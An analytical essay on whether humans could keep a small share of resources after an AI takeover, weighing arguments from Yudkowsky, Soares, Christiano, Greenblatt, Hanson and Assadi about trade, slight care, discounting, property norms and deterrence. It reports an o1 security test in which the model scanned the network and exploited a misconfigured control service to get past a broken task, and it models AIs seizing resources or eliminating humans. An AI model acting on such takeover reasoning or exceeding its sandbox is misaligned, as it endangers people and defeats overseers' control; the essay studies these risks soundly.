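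Even when the model works, it doesn't produce a secure small share. Where the AI skims or taxes, it takes without compensation and leaves humans whatever keeps them productive, which might be much less than they need to live well. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also covers slavery. A patient slave owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raised output. An argument about output would not protect people who live on what they own, as humans do in the standard case. If they owned a planet, they couldn't protect it by threatening to leave either, because an AI that wanted the planet would not mind if they left.

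### When human output is worth almost nothing

Both arguments depend heavily on the claim that human work would stay useful to AIs that were better at everything. The case for it rests on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task while giving up less than someone else would. Salib and Goldstein describe Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it valued more.

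That works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself, seize the power supply and let humans starve. They hope that a more capable AI would have fewer shortages, perhaps because it had built fusion reactors. They also suggest laws to stop AIs from improving at tasks where humans are still better. But in the standard case, only the AIs could enforce such laws.

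Comparative advantage shows that Alice gains by hiring Betty, but not that she gains more than she would by robbing her. Suppose hiring Betty saves Alice $200 a year on her tax return. If Alice discounts the future at 5% a year, the savings are worth $4,000 to her. If she could take Betty's $300,000 house without being punished or feeling any guilt, the prospect of losing those savings would hardly deter her.

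A small holding makes v small, but b may shrink with it. Suppose humans grow or make something on their land, and the AI could make at least as much from the same land and energy. If it takes the land, it gets all the output, whereas if it trades, it has to pay for what it gets. So b would be less than v however small the holding was, unless humans offered something the AI couldn't make for itself. As one possibility, Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have humans do certain things.

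Thompson's inequality gives the same answer. If human output is worth nothing, then T and s are both zero and the condition becomes δS ≥ S, which is impossible for any δ below 1 if the holding has any value. Patience therefore no longer helps. The AI might also replace the humans with its own machines, which would make s larger than T. Stealing would then be better in every period, and a patient AI would have even more reason to do it.

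In her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputes the idea that AIs would have no more reason to trade with humans than we have to trade with ants. She argues that ants could do many useful things for people, such as cleaning, chasing away other insects, or leaving a house so that the owner doesn't have to kill them, and that people would gladly give them food in return. The main obstacle is that nobody can explain the deal to an ant, whereas humans and AIs can talk to each other.

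Grace gives a good reason to doubt that a gap in ability rules out trade. But language doesn't make a service valuable. People would hire ants for small, awkward jobs that they have no better way of doing, while an AI might build machines for every job humans could offer to do. The deal in her house example also requires the weaker side to give up territory. Beekeepers benefit from bees without talking to them. They take honey and leave each hive enough food for the winter, as Thompson's patient autocrat would, but they have reason to keep doing this only while the bees are useful.

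Salib and Goldstein note that AIs with no need for human labour might still buy resources from humans, since a war would destroy some of those resources. However, they accept that this reason for peace would end once the resources had changed hands. By the time humans held only a small share, most of the resources would already have changed hands.

In Thompson's bleakest case, people who produce only enough to live on are safe because they have too little to be worth robbing. That safety would fail if the AI wanted the land they lived on. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal, but it might ruin their surroundings as a side effect of its own projects. He suggests that humans could bribe it to do less damage, if the terms were easy enough to define and enforce. Humans would have to find something the AI wanted, then trust it to keep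 its side of the bargain once it had the bribe.

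## Would a powerful AI leave so small a share alone?

An AI that needed nothing from humans might still leave their holding alone, either because it thinks the holding is too small to be worth taking or because it cares slightly about the people who live there. In the restraint condition, v ≤ c + b + r + k, the holding's small size lowers v, the AI's gain from taking it, while slight care raises k, how much the AI cares about the holder.

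### The argument from cheapness

In its popular form, the argument is that the solar system is so big that superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, would have no use for the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to it in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagined an AI building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, and asked what it would cost to leave a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

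πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth has a radius of about 6,400 km and is about 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI collecting the Sun's energy would lose only that fraction of its income by letting this light through. Yudkowsky compared such an AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, and Arnault does not send people $77 just because he would never miss it.

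Yudkowsky's argument does not assume that Arnault is mean. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but he would do so only if he wanted the cookie, and the size of his fortune does little to explain whether he wants it. If he spent $77 each on random things, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

If c, b, r and k are all zero in the restraint condition, the AI gains by taking the share whenever v is above zero, however large its total wealth. The share's small size only reduces how large the other terms must be for the AI to leave it alone. Yudkowsky's reply therefore defeats the argument that the AI would spare the share just because it is small, but not the argument that small size combined with a little care would be enough. He remarks that with care the solar system would not even need to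 be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growing food would take much more, though still a small part of the total.

Arnault may be a poor comparison, because humans already have their sunlight and would be asking the AI not to take it. A tycoon who ignored begging letters might still keep paying a $77 pension that came with a company he bought. But he would do so out of decency (k), for the sake of his reputation (r), or because a court would make him (c). An AI that lacked all three motives would have no reason to treat stopping a pension differently from withholding a gift.

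Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, considers in *But why would the AI kill us?* whether taking the holding would be worth the trouble. He points out that an AI can use both the Sun and the Earth's living things as sources of energy, so long as it gets more energy out of each than it spends. It wouldn't have to attack anyone, since the Earth would freeze once the Sun was enclosed. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival to it, which would give the AI another reason to remove them. Shulman replied in the comments that guarding humans would take few resources, since several superintelligent police for every person would not use much energy compared with the people's own bodies.

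### Whether an AI would want all the sunlight

If AIs were content with a few gigawatts each, v would be zero and the Earth would be safe. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to doubt that they would be. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also argues that training AIs to solve harder problems makes them more tenacious. In a 2024 security test, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control service, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the answer.

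That episode is good evidence of persistence at a set task but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, because the task had a definite end. Yudkowsky's more technical argument is that an AI satisfied with "good enough" might still build successors that are not, much as a lazy person might employ tireless servants. He also expects training to leave an AI with a jumble of wants, at least one of which could always be better satisfied with a little more energy.

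Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, concedes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that some AIs might dislike rapid industrial growth. But if only some of several AIs wanted it, the growth would happen unless the others agreed to prevent it or fought to stop it. The outcome would therefore depend mostly on the AIs that wanted the most, so humans could not rely on the others' contentment to protect their share.

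### Small in the cosmos, large nearby

The Earth's resources are negligible compared with 20 billion galaxies, but an AI starting out on the Earth has none of those galaxies yet. In *On Eating the Sun*, Jessica Taylor notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. The next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light years away. Mass matters to an AI because computers are made from it. Taylor cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's result that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass.

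Taylor concludes that advanced AIs would probably turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into machines, fuel and other supplies within 10,000 years. Rival AIs would do it to stay ahead of each other. Cooperating AIs might be warier of steps that are hard to undo, but she expects them to do it too, since they could later rebuild the machines into something else. Her argument is about incentives and assumes that the engineering is possible.

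An AI's first mines and factories would also be on the Earth. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, thought pollution from very rapid industrial growth was a more plausible danger to humans than a Dyson sphere. On this view, an AI that spared humans would mainly lose time, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by about a month. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and that it would lose well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. This is consistent with Ord's figures, since three galaxies move out of reach each year and a month's delay would therefore lose a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 80 billion.

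That price holds only for a perfectly patient AI. To one that discounts the future, delay makes everything it will ever have worth less.

| Discount on the future | Cost of one month's delay, as a fraction of everything the AI values |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 80 billion |
| 0.01% a year | 1 in 120,000 |
| 1% a year | 1 in 1,200 |
| 5% a year | 1 in 230 |

An AI that discounted the future by 5% a year, a rate many businesses would think modest, would sacrifice hundreds of millions of times more, by its own valuation, to spare humans than a perfectly patient one would. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would be less likely to seize power, since much of what they stood to gain would have lost its value to them by the time they had it.

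Rivalry between AIs has a similar effect. Christiano pointed out that a head start of a few days adds almost nothing to the total resources AIs can reach, but might win one AI a much larger share of them. He thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover. Leaving humans a share in a distant galaxy would take almost nothing from the AIs, but before humans could enjoy it, they would have to survive the years when their home was among the most valuable places within reach.

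### Whether training leaves any concern for humans

Christiano's main point was that an AI would gain so little from killing everyone that its attitude to humans would matter more than the gain. He put the extra resources at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. He argued that human societies would pay far more than that for goals as odd as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. Even a weak preference on the AI's part about whether humans survive could therefore decide whether they do.

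Christiano made the case at greater length in reply to Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, which argues that AIs would not automatically value the flourishing of other beings. He agreed with that, but objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, and he estimated that they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Given that evidence, he thought it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

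Yudkowsky, as Christiano summarised him, attributes human kindness to a string of accidents, such as people's need to trade favours and their habit of using empathy to predict one another. Christiano answered that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look easier to produce. He added that AI training has its own causes of kindness, since companies train AIs to imitate people who are often kind and reward the AIs for behaving kindly. But he conceded that long training in situations where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

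Humans are only one species, which is a small sample, and their behavior also shows how little slight care can achieve. People care somewhat about cows and still kill them for food. Christiano replies that people kill cows for a real benefit and wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small one. Soares mentions that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that horses with no economic use survive because some people enjoy having them around. In both cases, the animals' fate depends on what else their owners want.

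### Care for something slightly different

Soares granted that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thought there were very many ways to satisfy a weak creature's preferences, and that most would go badly. An AI that fulfilled every wish, for instance, might leave only the most careful people alive and well. He suspected that if humans met a young alien species, they would not simply give the aliens what they wanted, but would be tempted to teach them friendship.

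Christiano replied that ordinary people trying to help would notice if the other side hated the help, and would try something else. People usually respect others' wishes by leaving them some say over their own lives, which doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for them. Soares's subtler worry was that the weaker side might welcome each step and still end up somewhere it would have rejected at the start. Even so, the discussion moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with the wrong goals might keep humans alive and reshape them instead of killing them.

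Yudkowsky and Soares develop the worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's wants would distort one another. Many people want to preserve nature but would probably remove its parasites if they had the power, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to change them. Their illustrations, which they don't offer as predictions, include an AI that governs people forever by the values of the 2020s and one that counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms.

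Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about outright disaster, because an AI that wanted to help people could ask them whether they minded. His reply is weaker against gentle steering, which people might not notice. People who had slowly come to want whatever the AI preferred would still own their share, but only in name.

### Care that other aims outweigh

Even if an AI cares about the right thing, it might care too little to act. Let f be the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing humans, V the value it places on all those resources, and K the value it places on human survival. It spares them when

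K ≥ f × V

If f is one in a trillion, Christiano's lowest figure, and the AI could use 20 billion galaxies equally well, then f × V is a fiftieth of a galaxy, or about two billion stars at 100 billion stars per galaxy. An AI that merely preferred a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them would be unlikely to give up that much.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrated this objection with fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just eats peaches, and doesn't devote 1% of the pantry to apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight care he meant a willingness to spend a small fraction of one's resources, however large the total. In that case K grows in proportion to V, and the AI spares humans whenever the fraction it is willing to spend is at least f. He again drew on human behavior, suggesting that even people who lean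 towards utilitarianism probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter replied that caring in fixed fractions is a human quirk, and that superintelligences are unlikely to share it because it would interfere with many of their other abilities.

Nobody knows which kind of care training would produce, and the answer matters more than the exact size of f. Greenblatt guesses that AIs which took over would have about an 85% chance of being at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive. He puts the chance that this would not be enough at about 20%, for example because the AIs were impatient or racing each other. He also notes that organisations hardly ever pursue tiny goals unrelated to their main work, even when those goals need few resources. Together, his guesses give about a 70% chance that slight care exists and is enough. After adding deaths during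 the takeover itself and the chance that AIs actively want to harm people, he estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of everyone alive on average. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

Part of the 85% comes from the possibility that someone else would reward the AI for letting humans survive. Aliens it met later might do so. Surviving humans elsewhere might also run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the merciful ones, so a real AI could never be sure it wasn't being tested. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent that does something many similar agents value can expect them to do the same elsewhere. Soares called this idea "mumbojumbo", while Christiano thought it was enough for at least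 a tiny amount of concern. These reasons would restrain an AI only if it took them seriously.

### Spared but not secure

Greenblatt's estimates are about whether people survive, and an AI that cared slightly about humans might keep them alive without leaving them their share of resources. It could boil the oceans and keep humans in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks the scanning option might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with up to a billionth for preserving the Earth. An AI with very little concern for humans would have reason to choose whichever option satisfies that concern and uses the fewest resources, so humans might survive but lose the Earth.

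Humans who did keep their share would keep it only by a narrow margin. Suppose an AI was willing to give up a billionth of everything it valued to protect them. It would accept a month's delay for their sake only if it discounted the future by less than about one part in 80 million a year. A successor that discounted the future even slightly faster than that would refuse the delay, even if it cared about humans just as much. Leaving the share alone could also come to require a larger sacrifice, perhaps because a war between AIs made its location useful.

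If a dominant AI gives up little by sparing the holding and cares slightly about humans, that lowers p, the yearly chance that it comes to want the holding. It doesn't change q, the chance that the AI succeeds if it tries to take it. If q is 1, the holding's safety would depend entirely on p staying very low, even if the AI's aims changed or sparing the holding meant giving up more. If the AI did change its mind, humans would have nobody to appeal to and nothing to bargain with.

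## Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

If one AI later decided to take the human holding, others might still stop it, even if none of them cared about humans, for fear that it would rob them next. In the restraint condition, that fear counts towards r, the thief's lost standing with other powers.

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of this argument in 2009. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care less about whether the locals want their labour than about whether the locals respect the law and leave their savings alone. Hanson thought humans could live well among robots with quite different values if the robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves. He expected humans' savings to buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in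 such a rich universe.

Much depends on whether the same law covers humans and robots. A country that needs courts to protect its citizens' property can still treat outsiders differently. During the First World War the United States seized the property of German firms, including the American business of the drug maker Bayer. American owners had little reason to fear for their own property, because the law clearly distinguished them from enemy aliens. Robots could make a similar legal distinction between themselves and humans. To guard against this, Hanson's follow-up post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, recommends that humans and robots use the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible, and live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both.

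### Why an AI might object when another robs humans

Guive Assadi, who is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, has worked the idea out in most detail. He imagines the standard case with many AIs of differing ability, which can own property and earn wages. His argument has five steps:

1. AIs need secure property in order to trade, invest and specialise.
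2. Newer AIs keep overtaking older ones, so an AI can expect to become obsolete while it still owns things.
3. If AIs rob humans, they show that the strong may take from owners who no longer contribute anything.
4. Each AI then has to fear the same treatment, and AIs that expect robbery work and invest less.
5. So AIs have a reason to object when others rob humans, whether or not they care about humans.

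The second step separates Assadi's proposal from Salib and Goldstein's, which relies on AIs wanting to hire humans. Assadi assumes that humans may have nothing to sell.

Assadi's main example is Alaska. He puts the value of everything there, apart from federal property, at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a civil war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they don't seize this wealth mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards.

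Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for the AXRP podcast, was not convinced by the comparison. He said Alaskans would put up some fight, and other Americans can easily see themselves in an Alaskan's position. Alaskans also work, and they sell things the rest of the country buys. In the restraint condition, c, b, r and k are all above zero for Alaska, so Alaska's safety can't show that r alone would be enough, and in the standard case humans might have little besides r.

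Assadi doesn't think it matters that AIs may lack human feelings about ownership, because he doubts that such feelings explain property among humans. For most of history humans were hunter-gatherers, who generally require a successful hunter to share his kill and enforce the rule with ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. In Assadi's view, modern property survives because it is a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because they expect everyone else to. An AI that wanted only paperclips could take part in this arrangement by earning money to buy them, as long as it could not win a revolution alone.

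If he is right, this protection could outlast a change in what AIs want. Filan asked why property would matter if companies could train AIs to hand over their wages, since they could presumably train them to do anything else humans wanted. Assadi agreed that property would matter much less if such training worked forever. But he expects AIs' values to drift as some kinds of AI spread and others disappear, and he hopes property will protect humans once training no longer does.

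### What War Communism can show

Assadi's evidence for the harm done by insecure property comes mainly from Soviet Russia. Under War Communism, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants, outlawed private trade and took steps towards abolishing money. In his AXRP interview, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. He cited no source for these figures.

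Economic historians agree that there was a disaster. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russia's national income from 1913 to 1928. They found that the economy had done somewhat better in the First World War than earlier scholars thought, and correspondingly worse in the Civil War. The mixed economy of the 1920s did not fully recover these losses. In an earlier summary, *Russia's Real National Income*, Harrison and Markevich (2010) explicitly link the worse result to War Communism. These findings don't confirm Assadi's individual percentages, because national income covers the whole economy, not just factories or grain.

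The revised accounts support Assadi in one respect, because they shift some of the damage from the world war to the years when the Bolsheviks were confiscating property. But the civil war in those years also destroyed property and cut off supplies, regardless of ownership law. National totals alone can't separate the two causes.

Even if confiscation caused most of the damage, the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who ran the factories and grew the food, and a peasant who expects to lose his surplus has a reason to sow less. Humans in the standard case would produce nothing, so robbing them would reduce output only if it frightened the AIs who did the work. Assadi also observes that Nordic socialists gave up their plans to abolish property before they gained power, that modern China combines public ownership with a great deal of private business, and that Cambodia's attempt to abolish property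 in the 1970s ended in catastrophe. These are good reasons to think that a complex economy must protect its producers, but in none of them did robbing one unproductive group cause a general loss of trust. In his account of Indian removal in the United States, the drawback was that other tribes lost their reason to negotiate, not that white landowners became frightened.

Assadi also borrows from the German pastor Martin Niemöller, whose poem describes people staying silent while the Nazis came for one group after another. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime only when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. His story supports the claim that robbery can spread to more groups than people expect. It gives less reason to think that anyone will object in time, because Niemöller saw the danger only after the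 persecution had begun, and human owners would need AIs to see it before the first theft.

### Property for fewer owners

AIs might keep the benefits of property and still rob humans if they could agree on a new rule that left humans out. Assadi considers three rules they might choose.

The first would give everything to a single superintelligent AI. Such an AI would have no need for an economy and nobody else to reassure, and Assadi accepts that his argument fails against it. He thinks it is unlikely to arise. Most scenarios in which it does involve AIs improving their own software ever faster. In Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's model of this process, the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the answer is more than one and dies out if it is less than one. Estimates for other fields range from below one for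 soybean yields to between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. Assadi thinks the figure for AI in recent years is about as likely to be above one as below it. But recent progress also relied on more chips and more data, which would be hard to obtain during a sudden burst of software research. He therefore puts the chance of a software explosion at 5–10%.

He expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their abilities are uneven. At the start of 2026 he described models that beat almost all professional programmers in competitions but struggled to book a flight. Gaps like this may close quickly, but his argument requires only that AIs work alongside humans long enough to acquire property under human law. After that, he thinks, they would be stuck with rules descended from ours.

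Under the second rule, only AIs with superhuman skill at coordination would have property rights. If AIs could act together perfectly, they would not need property to keep the peace among themselves and could divide up what humans owned. Assadi doubts that AIs will ever coordinate so well. Intelligence doesn't remove hidden information or unenforceable promises, the two problems that lead rational states to war. Some writers expect AIs to inspect each other's code, but neural networks are opaque, even to the AIs that run on them. AIs built jointly to enforce treaties might help, though one side could hide a back door in them. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do but still judge one another partly by past behaviour, so he thinks robbing humans would damage AIs' trust in one another.

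This answer covers AIs with different goals. It doesn't cover copies of one system that already want the same things.

The third rule would give rights to AIs simply because they are AIs. Assadi replies that most of the world's many natural dividing lines never lead to war. Wars of extermination have usually come from an irrational ideology, or from forces that one side built as a deterrent and then used to keep its threats believable. He sees no reason why AIs should unite against humans when they could form mixed alliances, or alliances of some AIs against others. But he thinks enslaving AIs would give them one. In 1804, after Haiti's slaves had won their freedom, their leader ordered the killing of the remaining French. Giving AIs property would make the line between them and humans matter less, which was Hanson's advice too.

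### Owners who do nothing useful

Filan's strongest objection is that AIs might instead distinguish between owners who do useful work and owners who don't. Property helps people coordinate and rewards them for working, and neither benefit seems to require protecting people who produce nothing. The AIs could exclude humans and keep trading with each other.

Assadi answered by sorting AIs into three grades, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. The A systems may be useful today, but one day they probably won't be, and then they will be like humans, with savings and no work. A rule that denies resources to owners who don't work is bad for anyone who expects to retire. Assadi added that some AIs might want to retire, though he didn't want to rely on that.

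An AI that could always upgrade itself might not fear obsolescence. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan thought that would be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas brains did not evolve that way. Assadi's argument does not require upgrades for humans, but if upgrades worked only for AIs, step 2 would fail, because AIs would have no reason to expect to end up in the humans' position.

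Some AIs might also be so clearly the best that nobody could threaten them. Assadi thinks even these would have something to lose by robbing humans, because they would employ and trade with weaker AIs who did feel threatened. Filan imagined top AIs doing 60% of the work, weaker AIs doing 40% and humans doing none. If the top AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher pay.

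Suppose the top AIs pay the weaker ones $40 trillion a year, and robbing humans would make the weaker AIs ask for 0.1% more to cover the risk of being robbed too. That would cost the top AIs another $40 billion a year. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the robbery would have to bring in more than $800 billion to be worthwhile, so human holdings worth less than that would be safe. But this holds only if the weaker AIs react at all and the top AIs have to keep hiring them.

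Filan pointed out that the top AIs could take the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves. Human conquerors can't fill a territory with copies of themselves overnight. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own hardware, leaving nothing to steal, and that many simple jobs will always suit small, cheap models. If small models stay useful, the top AIs would gain nothing by killing them off, since they would have to build more. This argument holds only while small models can bargain. An AI too simple to understand the precedent set by seizing human property would not strike over it, and its owner could build it not to.

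### Jumps in the ability to cooperate

Filan also worried that AIs might develop a way of cooperating that humans could not learn, and that humans might then look to them much as ants look to people. Humans were the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if they already had every important tool for working together.

In reply, Assadi compared Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, yet Amazon doesn't take his stall. Assadi thinks owners take part in commerce at whatever level they can understand, provided both sides started in the same property system. Filan thought this was a good argument that few differences in sophistication matter, but a bad argument that there is no decisive difference left to find.

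The Amazon example is also weaker than it looks, because governments could punish Amazon for theft. In the standard case, only other AIs could punish an AI for theft, and whether they would is the question at issue.

Neither man could say much about what the new tool would be. The best candidate they discussed was an accurate simulation of another mind. Someone choosing a business partner could simulate the partner in a thousand situations to see whether he would commit fraud. Assadi thought digital copies of human brains could take part in this, even if simulating them took more computing power.

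Assadi gave Filan four replies about such a jump. It may never come, or it may matter no more than the gap between Amazon and the ice cream seller. If some AIs make the jump and others can't, the ones left behind will worry about being next. And humans might improve enough to make the jump themselves. Filan noted that a series of jumps would help Assadi's argument more than a single one, since AIs that had made the first would still have reason to fear the second. The worst case for human owners would be a single remaining jump that every AI made and no human could.

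### A model of who survives

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied a harsher version of this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, members of a group can eliminate one another, and no court or binding promise can stop them. Each member has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, part of a group can remove the rest if it holds more than half of the group's total power. Removed members never return. Everyone wants to stay in the group, and survivors do better when they hold a larger share of the remaining power.

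The survivors of one purge can go on to another, so members have to consider whether they would be removed next before they join a plot. A group is stable if no smaller part of it both holds a majority of the group's power and is itself stable. A group of one is always stable. A group of two is stable only if both members have exactly equal power, because otherwise the stronger will remove the weaker.

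| Powers | Who survives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 19 and 2 | All three | Nobody holds a majority of 41, and in any pair the stronger would go on to remove the weaker |
| 19, 19 and 2 | The two strongest | They hold 38 of 40, and neither could then remove the other |
| 20, 19 and 0.5 | The strongest alone | 20 is more than half of 39.5 |

In the first case, the member with 19 protects the weakest member without caring about it. Without the weakest, the total would be 39, so the member with 20 would hold a majority and the member with 19 would be removed next. Assadi's reasoning therefore works here even among ruthless players with no norms. In the second case, the two strong members are equal, so neither has to fear being removed next, and they remove the third.

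A member with no power never survives, because it is no use to anyone as a counterweight. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin give every member at least some power, but their rule extends easily to zero. If a group includes a powerless member, the other members hold all the power, so they can remove it if they are stable without it. If they are not stable, some smaller stable part of them holds a majority of their power, which is also a majority of the whole group's power because the powerless member adds nothing to the total. Either way, the original group was not stable.

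By this reasoning, AIs would not protect humans who had no power at all, because removing those humans would not change the balance of power between the AIs.

### Not knowing who will be weak later

The model leaves out the main worry of Assadi's AIs, which is that they could lose their power. Its members know how much power everyone has, and those amounts never change, so a strong member has no reason to imagine itself weak. In Assadi's world, an AI with a power of 19 today might have none in a century, so it could want a rule that protects powerless owners because it may need that rule itself.

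The value of the rule to one AI can be written as

r = u × d × W

where u is the chance that the AI will one day be as powerless as humans are, d is how much more likely others would then be to rob it because AIs had robbed humans, and W is the present value of what it would lose.

This reason for restraint gets stronger as the human holding gets smaller compared with what the AI owns. Suppose an AI owns 1% of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, which is 200 million, and could take the one galaxy that belongs to humans. Let u be 0.5 and ignore discounting. The AI would lose more than it gained if taking the galaxy raised d by more than one in 100 million. If the AI expected to become powerless only after 1,000 years and discounted the future by 1% a year, the threshold would still be only about one in 4,800.

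So the argument depends on whether d is above zero. AIs that robbed humans might tell each other, truthfully, that the case was special, because humans were never AIs and would never be useful again. If every AI believed this, they would learn nothing about their own prospects from the robbery. AIs that could read each other's intentions would also learn little from it. A small theft from an unusual victim may also be a weak precedent, so a tiny share might reduce d as well as v.

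Filan's best evidence on this point was how humans treat pigs. Humans could treat weaker creatures well in the hope that stronger AIs would follow their example, but mostly they don't. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about the matter, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, though they have thought about it. That suggests people don't give much weight to a distant successor's opinion, though perhaps few of them expect AIs to copy their conduct.

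The argument also fails if the AIs know which generation will be the last. Suppose they knew that nothing better than the tenth generation was physically possible. The tenth could then rob the ninth without fearing any successors. The ninth would expect this whatever it did, so it would gain nothing by sparing the eighth, and the same reasoning would run back to the first AIs and humans. Filan raised the possibility that AIs will one day reach such a limit. Assadi suggested that changes in society could keep making AIs obsolete even then, much as the best makers of one children's bracelet lose out when another comes into fashion, but he called this very speculative. An uncertain limit would do less harm to the argument than a known one, since it would be enough for each generation to worry that another might follow.

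Human property could be at risk even if only some AIs decided to seize it. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that after the first theft the others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs chose independently, the chance that at least one would steal is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but hoped that AIs would police each other, since any of them could undermine a system they all relied on.

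An AI that stole a galaxy from humans would keep all of it, while the damage to trust would fall on everyone. Each of the other AIs might therefore prefer to leave the punishment to someone else. States often leave aggressors unpunished for similar reasons, although AIs that lent to or employed the thief could each offer it worse terms without coordinating.

### Losing only part of the holding

Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He attributes most of the remaining danger to one AI, or one well-coordinated society of AIs, quickly outgrowing the rest of the economy. These are rough guesses he gave in conversation, and they don't estimate whether humans would keep everything they owned.

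He was less hopeful about that. When Filan asked whether humans might lose a tenth of their property in a war, Assadi said that wars and revolutions would continue and that some people would lose what they had. He also accepted that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, though he didn't call it just. His example was Thomas Jefferson's plan to push Native Americans into farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and settlers could have the rest. Taxes could also take part of a holding legally.

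If humans owned one galaxy and lost a tenth of their remaining stars in each war, they would have to lose about 240 wars to go from 100 billion stars to one, which would still be ample. But if one star is ample, almost all of the galaxy is surplus by Jefferson's standard, and AIs who took the surplus could tell one another that they had left the owners enough to live on.

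## How much power would be enough to protect a small share?

Under the restraint condition, humans could protect a small share with much less power than the AIs have. If they had to match the AIs' power, the proposal would fail immediately, because a negligible fraction of all resources can't support equal power. Taking even the surplus of a galaxy would use up some force, which the condition counts as c. The AIs stop gaining from taking the share once c, added to the dealings and standing they would lose and their care for humans, reaches v, the value of the share.

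### Deterrence without parity

In the 1960s France built nuclear weapons knowing that it could never match the Soviet arsenal. Its strategists spoke of the weak deterring the strong. They reasoned that the Soviet Union would gain less from conquering France than it would lose if France destroyed a few Soviet cities in return.

Suppose a small holder has n weapons, each with a chance s of surviving an attack and reaching its target, where it does damage D. Attacking does not pay when

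n × s × D ≥ v

This condition does not depend on the attacker's total wealth, because an AI rich enough to hardly notice the damage would hardly notice the prize either.

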